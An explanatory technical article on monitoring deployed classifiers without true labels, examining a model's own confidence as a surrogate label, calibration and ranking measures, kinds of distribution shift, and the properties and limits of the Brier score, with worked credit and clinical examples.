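# A Model's Own Confidence as a Substitute for Labels, and the Brier Score as the Loss

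## Why monitors need substitutes for labels, and what confidence offers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers trained on data also output a probability for each class. To find out how often a classifier is right, someone has to compare its answers with true labels, the classes the inputs really belong to. Developers usually have a labelled dataset for this before release, but labels become scarce once the model is in use. Several fields therefore use a label surrogate, a stand-in for the missing true label, which is most often the model's own probabilities. Engineers use surrogates to estimate accuracy and monitor deployed systems, statisticians use them to fill out datasets, and developers of language models use them to score answers and train further models. In every case, it matters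 how well a model's probabilities indicate its own errors.

In consumer credit, labels can be late or missing. The label for a loan is whether the borrower repaid it, which can take years to find out. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies 2012 applications to the lending platform LendingClub, has to leave out every loan whose outcome has not yet matured. Rejected applicants never get a label. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank rejected 5,780 and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The accepted loans are not representative of the rejected applications, because the bank turned away the people it judged most likely to default.

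Hospitals face shorter delays, but the stakes are higher. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Labels for a model predicting transfer to intensive care arrived within one to three days, while labels for a diagnostic support tool took two to eight weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the "blind period".

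Automation can also cut off the supply of labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting software report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, which UK law currently forbids. Hospitals now catch mistakes partly by auditing discrepancies between reports, and those audits would end once radiologists stopped reading the X-rays.

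### What a monitor has to estimate

A loss is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is, given its label. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a population of inputs, so under 0–1 loss the risk is the error rate.

A monitor has to compare two risks. One is the risk on source data, the labelled data from the conditions in which developers validated the model. The other is the risk on deployment data, which the model meets in use and which is mostly unlabelled. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, state the condition for an alarm as

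deployment risk > source risk + tolerance.

If a model's error rate was 10% in validation and its owner tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the alarm should sound when the error rate exceeds 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare risk, which is the error rate in this example, because many changes in the data don't harm the model's performance. A monitor that reacts to every change in the inputs will raise false alarms, and each one can lead to a needless investigation or retraining.

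The source side is easy, since the labels are there. For the deployment side, suppose a lender runs a classifier that forecasts how each loan on its books will end, with three possible classes. Four loans have since ended, which allows a comparison:

| Loan | P(on time) | P(late) | P(default) | Most likely class | Confidence | True label | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | on time | 0.90 | on time | 0 |
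| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | on time | 0.70 | late | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | late | 0.80 | late | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | default | 0.60 | default | 0 |

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its answer, which here is the largest of the three class probabilities. One of the four forecasts was wrong, so the average loss is 0.25. This is a rough estimate of the risk because it is based on only four loans.

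Before the loans end, the last two columns are blank. One way to fill in the labels is to take the most likely class and treat it as the truth, which makes it a hard self-label. Under 0–1 loss this achieves nothing. The prediction and the label are now the same entry, so every loss is 0 however bad the model is. (Losses that depend on the probabilities themselves, such as the squared loss behind the Brier score, do not collapse in this way.)

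A soft self-label keeps all three probabilities in the row and treats them as the distribution of the true label. For loan 2, a label drawn from that distribution would differ from "on time" with probability 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the expected 0–1 loss is 0.30, which is 1 minus the confidence. The expected losses for the four loans are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, and their average is 0.25. This average equals the true figure only because of the numbers used in the example. With a real model, the match depends on calibration.

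### Calibration and ranking

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence value s,

P(correct | confidence = s) = s.

When a model is calibrated, 80% of the forecasts it makes with confidence 0.8 turn out right. This definition applies within a particular distribution of inputs and labels, which is important for monitoring because the same unchanged model can be calibrated on last year's borrowers and badly off on this year's. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, points out that calibration is also a property of groups of predictions. It gives the share of 0.8-confidence forecasts that are right but does not show whether any particular one is.

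The definition constrains only the top probability. A stricter version requires that, among all cases with the same probability vector, say (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the true classes occur in those proportions. A soft self-label uses the whole vector, so if the loss also depends on the lower probabilities, its estimate can be wrong even when the top probability is calibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

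ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine predictions sorted by confidence into five equal-width bins. The top bin holds three predictions, with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. Only the 0.92 prediction is wrong, so the bin's accuracy is 0.667, which is 0.2 below its average confidence of 0.867. The other two occupied bins hold four and two predictions and have gaps of 0.0625 and 0.045. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is about 0.104.

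That number changes easily with the choice of bins. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18. One of the confidences is exactly 0.70, which is now the boundary between two bins, and moving it to the upper bin raises the ECE to 0.24. Nine predictions are very few, and ECE is more stable on larger samples, but Brom notes that it still depends on the binning and is too high when bins contain few predictions. Kivimäki and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which makes the result less sensitive to the number of bins.

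A monitor may also need to tell wrong answers from right ones, which calibration alone doesn't make possible. This requires ranking, meaning that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact numbers. Two toy models show that either property can occur without the other.

In Pavlovic's example of a calibrated model, ten images show seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and the model answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. It is right seven times in ten, so its ECE is 0, and its soft self-labels correctly imply an error rate of 30%. But its confidence doesn't help find the three mistakes, because it is the same for all ten images.

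An overconfident model might also get seven images right and three wrong, but with confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.978, so the soft self-labels imply an error rate of 2.2%, while the true rate is 30%. Flagging every answer with confidence below 0.97 would still catch all three mistakes and no right answers, but choosing that threshold requires some labelled examples.

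The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting ties as half a win. The always-cat model scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and the overconfident model scores 1.

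Both patterns occur in practice. Kopanitsa found that the AUROC of the system that predicted transfers to intensive care fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. AUROC here measures how well the risk scores separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. Over the same period the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and it later reached 0.71, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

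*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which temperature scaling improved ECE but AUROC stayed poor. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Here it pulled confidence on all questions down towards the average accuracy.

### Three kinds of shift

Deployment data can differ from source data in its inputs, in its label frequencies, or in the link between input and label.

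- Under covariate shift the inputs change while the link stays fixed: a lender gets more self-employed borrowers, who repay as self-employed borrowers always did.
- Under label shift the class frequencies change while each class looks the same as before: flu season brings more flu patients, with the usual symptoms.
- Under concept shift the same input comes to have a different label: living costs rise, and borrowers with the same income and credit history as last year's start to miss payments.

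Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that in the medical case, a mutation or a partly effective vaccine may alter the symptoms while the number of patients is also changing.

Covariate shift shows up in unlabelled data, and label shift usually does too, but the data can leave it unclear which has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes whose inputs form two overlapping bell curves. In deployment, the proportions in which the curves are mixed change. The unlabelled data fit a pure covariate shift and a pure label shift equally well, but the classifier's error rate differs between the two, so no amount of unlabelled data can determine the true error rate.

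A monitor without labels cannot detect concept shift on its own, when the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Anything the monitor computes without labels is a function of the inputs, including the model's confidence, because a fixed model always gives the same probabilities for the same input. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the distribution of any such function has not changed either, whatever has happened to the labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and describes the limit as a mathematical one that better engineering cannot remove. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that unlabelled deployment data can determine a model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift already determine the relationship between input and label.

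Suppose, for example, that the economy worsens, and loan 1 in the loan table ends late while loan 3 ends in default. Three of the four forecasts are now wrong, so the average loss is 0.75. The probabilities in the table haven't changed, so the estimate from soft self-labels is still 0.25.

Experiments support this argument. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, changed the labels of a set of test images but not the images. A detector that pooled per-image error scores then performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.500. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) adds late labels to this problem. Its simulated drift in a mental-health classifier caused no detectable change in the most important inputs. A detector that used true labels fired soon after the decline began when the labels came instantly, but it never fired within the simulation when they came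 after realistic delays of months to years.

Pure concept shift is the worst case, and actual deployments are often easier to monitor. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late-arriving data increased before or as calibration worsened, and both can be detected without labels. However, these signs came from the hospital's data systems, not from the models' confidence scores.

### Why self-labelling is circular

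A model's confidence is available as soon as it makes each prediction, and most classifiers produce it without extra work. If confidence were a reliable substitute for labels, monitors could estimate the model's performance without waiting for labels to arrive.

Self-labels can miss errors because the confidence and the errors come from the same model. Suppose a credit model has learned from good years that steady employment means repayment. When a whole industry starts to fail, the model will still forecast repayment for that industry's workers with high confidence, because the same learned association produces both the forecast and the confidence. The self-label then counts the wrong forecast as correct. Self-labels can reveal mistakes made with low confidence, for example when an input falls between two classes, but mistakes built into what the model has learned are much harder to detect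 this way.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that orders groceries and books a delivery slot. Every call to the shop's software returned a success code, and the agent stated a confidence of 0.90. The order failed because the agent had left out the delivery date and the software had filled in today's. The omission that caused the failure also left nothing in the record to lower the agent's confidence. Zhang and colleagues draw on research about human judgement to make the general point that agreement with oneself measures reliability rather than validity.

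Calibration adds information that the model could not provide about itself. Developers check the model's confidence against true labels on source data and learn how often an answer given with 0.8 confidence is correct. Using self-labels in deployment assumes that this relationship still holds there. Solozobov objects that concept shift damages calibration, so confidence-based estimates become least reliable when a monitor most needs them, and are typically too optimistic.

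A monitor also cannot check whether calibration has survived without deployment labels, because calibration is defined by how often predictions are correct. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that monitors that use no labels rely on calibration assumptions that are difficult to validate for their guarantees against false alarms. A modest number of true labels would at least allow a test. For the chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the films the software has called normal.

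## What the squared loss measures, with a true label and with the model's own

The 0–1 loss counts a wrong answer the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The Brier loss also depends on the probabilities. For one example with true class y, it is

Brier loss = ½ Σ (f_c − 1[y = c])²,

where the sum runs over the classes, f_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and 1[y = c] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The list of those ones and zeros is called the one-hot label. Loan 2 in the loan table had the forecast (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for on time, late and default, and it ended late. Its one-hot label is (0, 1, 0), so its loss is ½(0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01) = 0.57. The other three loans, whose most likely class was right, have losses of 0.008, 0.033 and 0.13. The Brier score is the average of the Brier loss over many examples, which is 0.185 for these four.

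Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to address dishonest forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complains that forecasters learn to game the verification system by announcing whatever scores best instead of what they expect to happen. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster with no skill who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. The paper also tabulates 85 forecasts, which were overconfident. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

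Authors still use several versions under the same name. Here they are with their values for loan 2:

| Version | Formula for one example | Range | Loan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier's sum | Σ (f_c − 1[y = c])² | 0 to 2 | 1.14 |
| Half the sum | ½ Σ (f_c − 1[y = c])² | 0 to 1 | 0.57 |
| Mean over K classes | (1/K) Σ (f_c − 1[y = c])² | 0 to 2/K | 0.38 |
| Top-label | (confidence − 1[answer is right])² | 0 to 1 | 0.49 |
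| True-class | (1 − f_y)² | 0 to 1 | 0.64 |

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses half the sum for monitoring. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) divides the sum by the number of classes instead. The last two versions come from the appendix of Podkopaev and Ramdas, who also define half the sum. With two classes, half the sum, the top-label version and the true-class version all reduce to (p − y)², where p is the probability of one class and y is 1 if that class occurs and 0 if not.

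### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose that loans with a certain forecast f end in the three classes with true probabilities q. For a loan that ends in class y, expanding the square gives a loss of ½(1 − 2f_y + ‖f‖²), where ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Averaging over the possible endings replaces f_y with f·q, the sum of the products f_c q_c. The expected loss is therefore ½(1 − 2f·q + ‖f‖²). Adding and subtracting ½‖q‖² turns this into

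E_q[loss] = ½‖f − q‖² + ½(1 − ‖q‖²).

The second term depends only on how unpredictable the loans are, so the model can't change it. The first term is zero when f = q and positive otherwise, so only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss. This makes the squared loss strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) contrasts strict propriety with plain propriety, which allows other forecasts to tie with the true probabilities. The 0–1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the same top class has the same expected loss.

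Some losses that look sensible fail this test. Under the absolute difference |p − y|, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a lower loss from reporting 100% (0.30) than from reporting 70% (0.42).

Once there are three classes, the honest forecast also fails to minimize the expected loss in the top-label and true-class versions. With q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the honest forecast has an expected top-label loss of 0.25. The forecast (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) gives the least likely class the highest probability, yet its expected loss is only 0.18, because it is easier to predict whether an answer is right when it is wrong 80% of the time than when it is wrong half the time. For the true-class version, exaggerating to (0.61, 0.36, 0.03) lowers the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.39. A fixed model in deployment doesn't adjust its forecasts to lower the loss, but the top-label version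 can still mislead a monitor. If accuracy falls from 50% to 20% and confidence falls with it, the top-label score improves.

In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas with four overlapping classes, label shift raised their three versions of the Brier score by similar amounts on average. But the top-label version did not rise significantly in the region where all four classes overlap.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

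In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the two-class Brier score into three terms. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 100 loans a probability of default, and it uses only two values:

| Forecast | Loans | Defaults | Share that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives every loan the overall default rate. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

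Reliability is the average squared difference between each forecast and the default rate among the loans given that forecast. The forecast of 0.10 is exact and the forecast of 0.80 is 0.20 too high, so the term is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. Lower values are better, despite the term's name.

Resolution is the average squared distance between those shares and the overall rate: 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.060. It is high when the model separates risky loans from safe ones. Putting the terms together,

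Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.166.

Scoring the 100 loans one by one gives the same number. You therefore can't tell from a single score which of the terms produced it, and two models with equal scores can have quite different faults.

Most models output many different probabilities, so analysts sort them into bins, and then the terms no longer add up exactly. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains that replacing each forecast with its bin's average creates a new set of forecasts with its own score. Siegert instead calculates the terms as differences between scores. In the example, recalibrated forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60 would score 0.150. Reliability is then 0.166 − 0.150, and resolution is 0.21 − 0.150. For several classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas derive a matching split into calibration error,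 sharpness and intrinsic uncertainty.

### What a low score leaves open

The model in this example is overconfident about 40 loans and scores 0.166. A model that gives every loan a 30% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, which is worse. The miscalibrated model should score better, because the lender can use its predictions to identify the risky loans.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) says it is incorrect to equate a low Brier score with good calibration, and Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists this among five common misreadings in clinical research. Recent publications still interpret the score this way. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* treats lower scores as a sign of better calibration, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025)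 describes 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it adds that the score also reflects accuracy.

Simulations in the 2025 preprint of that paper show that biased forecasts of one outcome can get a better Brier score than the true probabilities of another. Hoessly took true risks of osteoporosis from a statistical model of survey data and added 0.1 to each. These biased forecasts had a median score of 0.064, while the true probabilities of smoking, from the same survey, had a median score of 0.168. The osteoporosis forecasts scored lower despite the bias because only 7% of the people had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked.

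The misreading is partly right, though. A Brier score of exactly 0 rules out miscalibration, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that the square root of the score is an upper bound on calibration error. But the bound is loose: for the biased osteoporosis forecasts it is 0.25, while the actual error was 0.1.

Two more of the misreadings that Hoessly lists matter for monitoring. If each patient has a 50% risk, the best possible forecast scores 0.25, so it is a mistake to assume that a perfect model scores 0. The score also depends on the data, so a lower score on different data doesn't always mean a better model. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast follows it exactly, the expected loss rises by 0.07, while overstating a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.1² = 0.01. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models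 will succeed, also warns that the scale of the score depends on the base rate.

When a monitor detects a rise in the Brier score, the model may have become worse or the cases may just be harder. The alarm is justified either way because the risk has gone up, but if the cases are harder, retraining may not help.

Chance also affects the score. In Hoessly's simulation with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts for 300 people scored between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median score of 0.179, which is inside that range, so a few hundred labels may not be enough to distinguish them from perfect forecasts.

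### Two objections to the score itself

Assel and colleagues (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that a better Brier score does not necessarily lead to better decisions. They prefer net benefit, the share of patients a test correctly flags minus a weight times the share it wrongly flags. The weight depends on how high a patient's risk has to be before a doctor would act.

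Suppose 20% of patients have a disease. Test A finds half of the sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Test B finds 95% of the sick and wrongly flags half of the healthy. If their answers are treated as probabilities of 0 or 1, A has a Brier score of 0.14 and B scores 0.41, which is much worse. But a doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 10% is counting a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. For that doctor, the net benefit is 0.096 for A and 0.146 for B, so the doctor should choose B.

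Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reply that the Brier score does measure the cost of decisions, only averaged over every possible trade-off between the two errors. Let a needless treatment cost c and a missed case 1 − c, and let the doctor treat when the forecast p is at least c. A sick patient goes untreated whenever c is above p. Averaged over all values of c between 0 and 1, the cost is

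∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = ½(1 − p)²,

which is half the patient's Brier loss. The same calculation for a healthy patient gives ½p². (The theorem in the paper leaves out the factor of two, but the paper's own table of costs requires it. It makes no difference to which model ranks higher.) For doctors who only care about thresholds between, say, 5% and 20%, Flores and colleagues average over that range alone. Millard and Flach, in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, also find a close link between the plots of net benefit that doctors use and a cost plot called the Brier curve.

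This reply in effect concedes the objection for the ordinary score. A lender who knows what a default costs shouldn't assume that a 0.05 rise in the Brier score always means losing the same amount of money.

The other objection is that a wrong answer can score better than a right one. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, compare two forecasts for a case whose true class is the second of three. The forecast (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) picks the right class but has a Brier loss of 0.33, higher than the 0.26 for (0.51, 0.49, 0), which picks the wrong class. Ahmadian et al. add a penalty for every wrong answer, large enough that no wrong answer can beat a right one, and show that the penalized score is still strictly proper.

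This is not obviously a fault. The Brier loss is meant to score the probabilities, and the true class had a probability of 49% in the wrong forecast but only 34% in the right one. Anyone who also wants to count mistakes can report the error rate as well.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same authors, weakens the case for a large penalty. It shows that the original penalty was four times as large as necessary with three classes and about twice as large with twenty. With two classes, no penalty is needed. Ahmadian stresses that the guarantee is about single predictions and does not establish which model has the better average. In the paper's experiments with ten classes, larger penalties tended to select models that classified better, but the differences could have been noise, and the pattern did not appear with 47 classes. Ahmadian also found that the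 released code combined a penalty meant for Brier's sum with the mean over classes, which made the penalty tens to hundreds of times too large.

### Why a monitor needs a bounded loss

The usual alternative to the Brier loss is the log loss, −log f_y, which is also strictly proper. It has no upper limit, though, and is infinite when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.

A monitor has to estimate how large the risk could be from a sample. Suppose one loan in 10,000 defaults after the model gave default a probability of exactly 0. The true risk under log loss is then infinite, but a sample of 1,000 loans has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Under the Brier loss, these loans can add at most 0.0001 to the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow only bounded losses because, with an unbounded loss, we can't say how far the sample average is from the true risk without further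 assumptions about the data.

For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 with 1,000 independent labelled examples, meaning that the chance of the true risk exceeding the sample average by more than 0.039 is at most 5%. Raising every probability to at least one in a million caps the log loss at 13.8, but the same bound then gives a margin of 0.53, which is useless for most purposes.

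Because the Brier loss is bounded, it can favor a forecast that calls a possible event impossible. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier loss of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. Many people would prefer the forecast of 25%, because the other rules out something that happens one time in ten. The ranking depends only on each forecast's distance from the true probability, so the Brier loss is a poor guide where the main fear is a rare disaster that the model called impossible.

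### One forecast and three kinds of label

All of this assumed true labels. To see what happens without them, take the forecast for loan 2 again, f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and suppose that loans with this forecast really end on time, late and in default with probabilities q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The model is overconfident. The three kinds of label give the three possible losses different weights:

| Ending | Brier loss | Weight with true labels | Weight with soft self-labels | Weight with the hard self-label |
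|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Late | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Default | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Expected loss** | | **0.34** | **0.23** | **0.07** |

The soft self-label leaves out about a third of the true risk and the hard self-label about four fifths.

Under 0–1 loss the corresponding figures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The last figure, for the hard self-label, is 0 for any forecast, as the loan table showed, so a hard self-label carries information only if the loss depends on the probabilities. The Brier loss of 0.07 would rise if the model became less confident, which a monitor could detect. This matters for the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues, which uses hard labels from a second model but also allows the deployed model to supply them.

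The true expected loss is the sum of ½‖f − q‖² = 0.03, which the model's overconfidence adds, and ½(1 − ‖q‖²) = 0.31, which even the best possible forecast for these loans would have. But the soft self-label is off by 0.11, almost four times as much as the overconfidence adds.

### How far self-labels understate the risk

With soft self-labels, the model's own probabilities take the place of q in the expected loss, which becomes ½(1 − ‖f‖²). Subtracting this from the true expected loss gives the gap:

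½(1 − 2f·q + ‖f‖²) − ½(1 − ‖f‖²) = ‖f‖² − f·q = **f·(f − q)**.

In the example this is 0.54 − 0.43 = 0.11. Monitoring uses the average gap over all inputs, which is zero under full calibration, the stricter version that covers every class probability. Calibration of the top probability alone isn't enough to make the average zero. If the forecast is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the true proportions are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the confidence of 0.5 is correct but the gap is 0.09.

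The gap can also be negative. If the model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the self-estimate is 0.31 and the true expected loss is 0.26. The model is underconfident, so the self-estimate is 0.05 too high. The average gap can therefore be near zero because overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others.

For the hard self-label, the expected loss is ½(1 − 2 max f + ‖f‖²), where max f is the largest probability. The gap is now

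½(1 − 2f·q + ‖f‖²) − ½(1 − 2 max f + ‖f‖²) = **max f − f·q**.

The gap is never negative, because f·q is a weighted average of the model's probabilities and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Calibration doesn't remove the gap. If q = f in the example, the true expected loss is 0.23, but the hard self-label still gives 0.07. The gap closes only when the top answer is always right or when every class that occurs ties with it for the highest probability. A model trained on the self-label loss can lower it just by becoming more confident.

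With two classes the soft gap has a simpler form. If the model gives an event the probability p and the true probability is q, the true expected loss is p² − 2pq + q and the self-estimate is p(1 − p). The difference is

**(2p − 1)(p − q)**.

Suppose the model was calibrated at p = 0.9 before release, and the true probability q then fell to 0.7 while p stayed the same. The true expected loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but the self-estimate stays at 0.09, so a monitor that relies on it won't raise an alarm at any tolerance.

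The formula also shows why miscalibration too small to harm the forecasts noticeably can still distort the self-estimate. An error of ε in the forecast adds ε² to the true expected loss but shifts the gap by (2p − 1)ε. At p = 0.9, an error of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the true expected loss and puts the self-estimate off by 0.016, which is 40 times as much.

At p = 0.5 the gap is zero, since the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call such points blind spots, because the self-estimate of the loss is exactly right there even though the forecast can be badly wrong. Their main result concerns a second model trained with true labels to predict the first model's loss. If it is more accurate than the self-estimate, the inputs where the two disagree point to groups on which the first model is miscalibrated.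 The reverse also holds, so finding a better loss estimate is about as hard as finding such groups. A hospital might find a better estimate using patient records that the original developers never had.

The soft gap is an old result, and one early use was to assess human judgement. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) used it in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, which dates from about 1989 and went online in 2013. They asked three heart specialists how newborns with each of 27 diseases would present, then compared the answers with 200 real cases. For each answer, they subtracted the loss expected under the specialists' own probabilities from the actual loss. A positive average means overconfidence, and a negative one means the probabilities were not extreme enough.

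The specialists had estimated that babies with aortic stenosis, a narrowing at the outlet of the heart, had about a 95% chance of heart failure as the main problem and about a 5% chance of a murmur without symptoms. One baby had the murmur without symptoms, which gave a loss of 0.91, while the specialists' own probabilities implied an expected loss of 0.04. Over all the questions, their probabilities were fairly reliable but somewhat too extreme. Of the 3,210 findings they had given zero probability, 74 occurred.

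With some true labels, the same subtraction becomes a statistical test, known as Spiegelhalter's z-test. For two classes, the actual loss minus the self-estimate is (y − p)(1 − 2p) for each case. The test adds these up and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if the model were calibrated:

z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)].

For the lender's 100 loans, the actual losses add up to 16.6 and the self-estimates to 11.8. The difference is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so z = 2.0, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96. With 400 loans in the same proportions, z would be 4.0.

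*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) counts as a strength that the test gives the most weight to forecasts near 0 or 1. The test gives almost no weight to forecasts near 0.5, so it has the same blind spot. *Weighted Brier Score* adds that the test assesses calibration only globally. A lender's model that is overconfident about one group of borrowers and underconfident about another could get a z close to 0.

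## Estimating accuracy by averaging confidence

Under 0–1 loss, soft self-labels give an estimated error rate of 1 minus the mean confidence, so the mean confidence is itself an estimate of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues call this method average confidence. Researchers had long used it as the simple baseline that a new method should beat, but the papers that did so never worked out when it gives the right answer. (Two of the four authors work at NannyML, whose monitoring library uses the same estimate.)

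### Why it works for a calibrated model

Let S be the confidence of a random deployment prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging both sides of the calibration condition, P(C = 1 | S = s) = s, over the confidences that occur in deployment gives

E[S] = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = P(C = 1).

The left side is the expected confidence and the right side is the accuracy. The mean of n confidences has the same expectation as a single confidence, so it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

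The estimate is also consistent, meaning that it converges to the accuracy as n grows. A confidence lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is μ, its variance is at most μ(1 − μ), which is never more than ¼. The mean of n independent confidences therefore has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which shrinks to zero.

If we had true labels for the n predictions and counted the right answers, the variance of the measured accuracy would be exactly μ(1 − μ)/n, which equals the bound. So for a calibrated model, the average confidence is at least as precise an estimate of long-run accuracy as n true labels. But the model has to be calibrated on the deployment data, and we can't check that without labels.

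### How much a single batch varies

Monitors often work with batches of a few hundred predictions, and a calibrated model's accuracy on any one batch can differ by chance from its average confidence. If the predictions are independent and each is right with probability equal to its confidence sᵢ, the number of right answers follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from tossing coins with different biases. Its mean is Σ sᵢ and its variance is Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

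If a model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.9, we expect 90 right answers with a variance of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. The standard deviation is 3 answers, so the standard error of the batch's accuracy is 0.03. The central 95% of the distribution runs from 84 to 95 right answers. If 80 of the predictions had confidence 1 and the other 20 had confidence 0.5, the mean confidence would still be 0.9, but the standard error would fall to 0.022 because only those 20 answers would be uncertain.

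Kivimäki and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated confidences that were calibrated by construction, with batches of 100 to 500 predictions and 10,000 trials for each setting. The 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy about 95% of the time. The bands NannyML's library used at the time were far too wide. Their width depended on the size of the batch but not on the confidences in it.

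These intervals account only for chance. If the model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time, the interval for 100 predictions is still 84 to 95 correct. With 10,000 predictions, it narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%, so more data makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

### Where the bias comes from

For a model that isn't calibrated, the same averaging step gives

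E[S] − P(C = 1) = E[S − P(C = 1 | S)].

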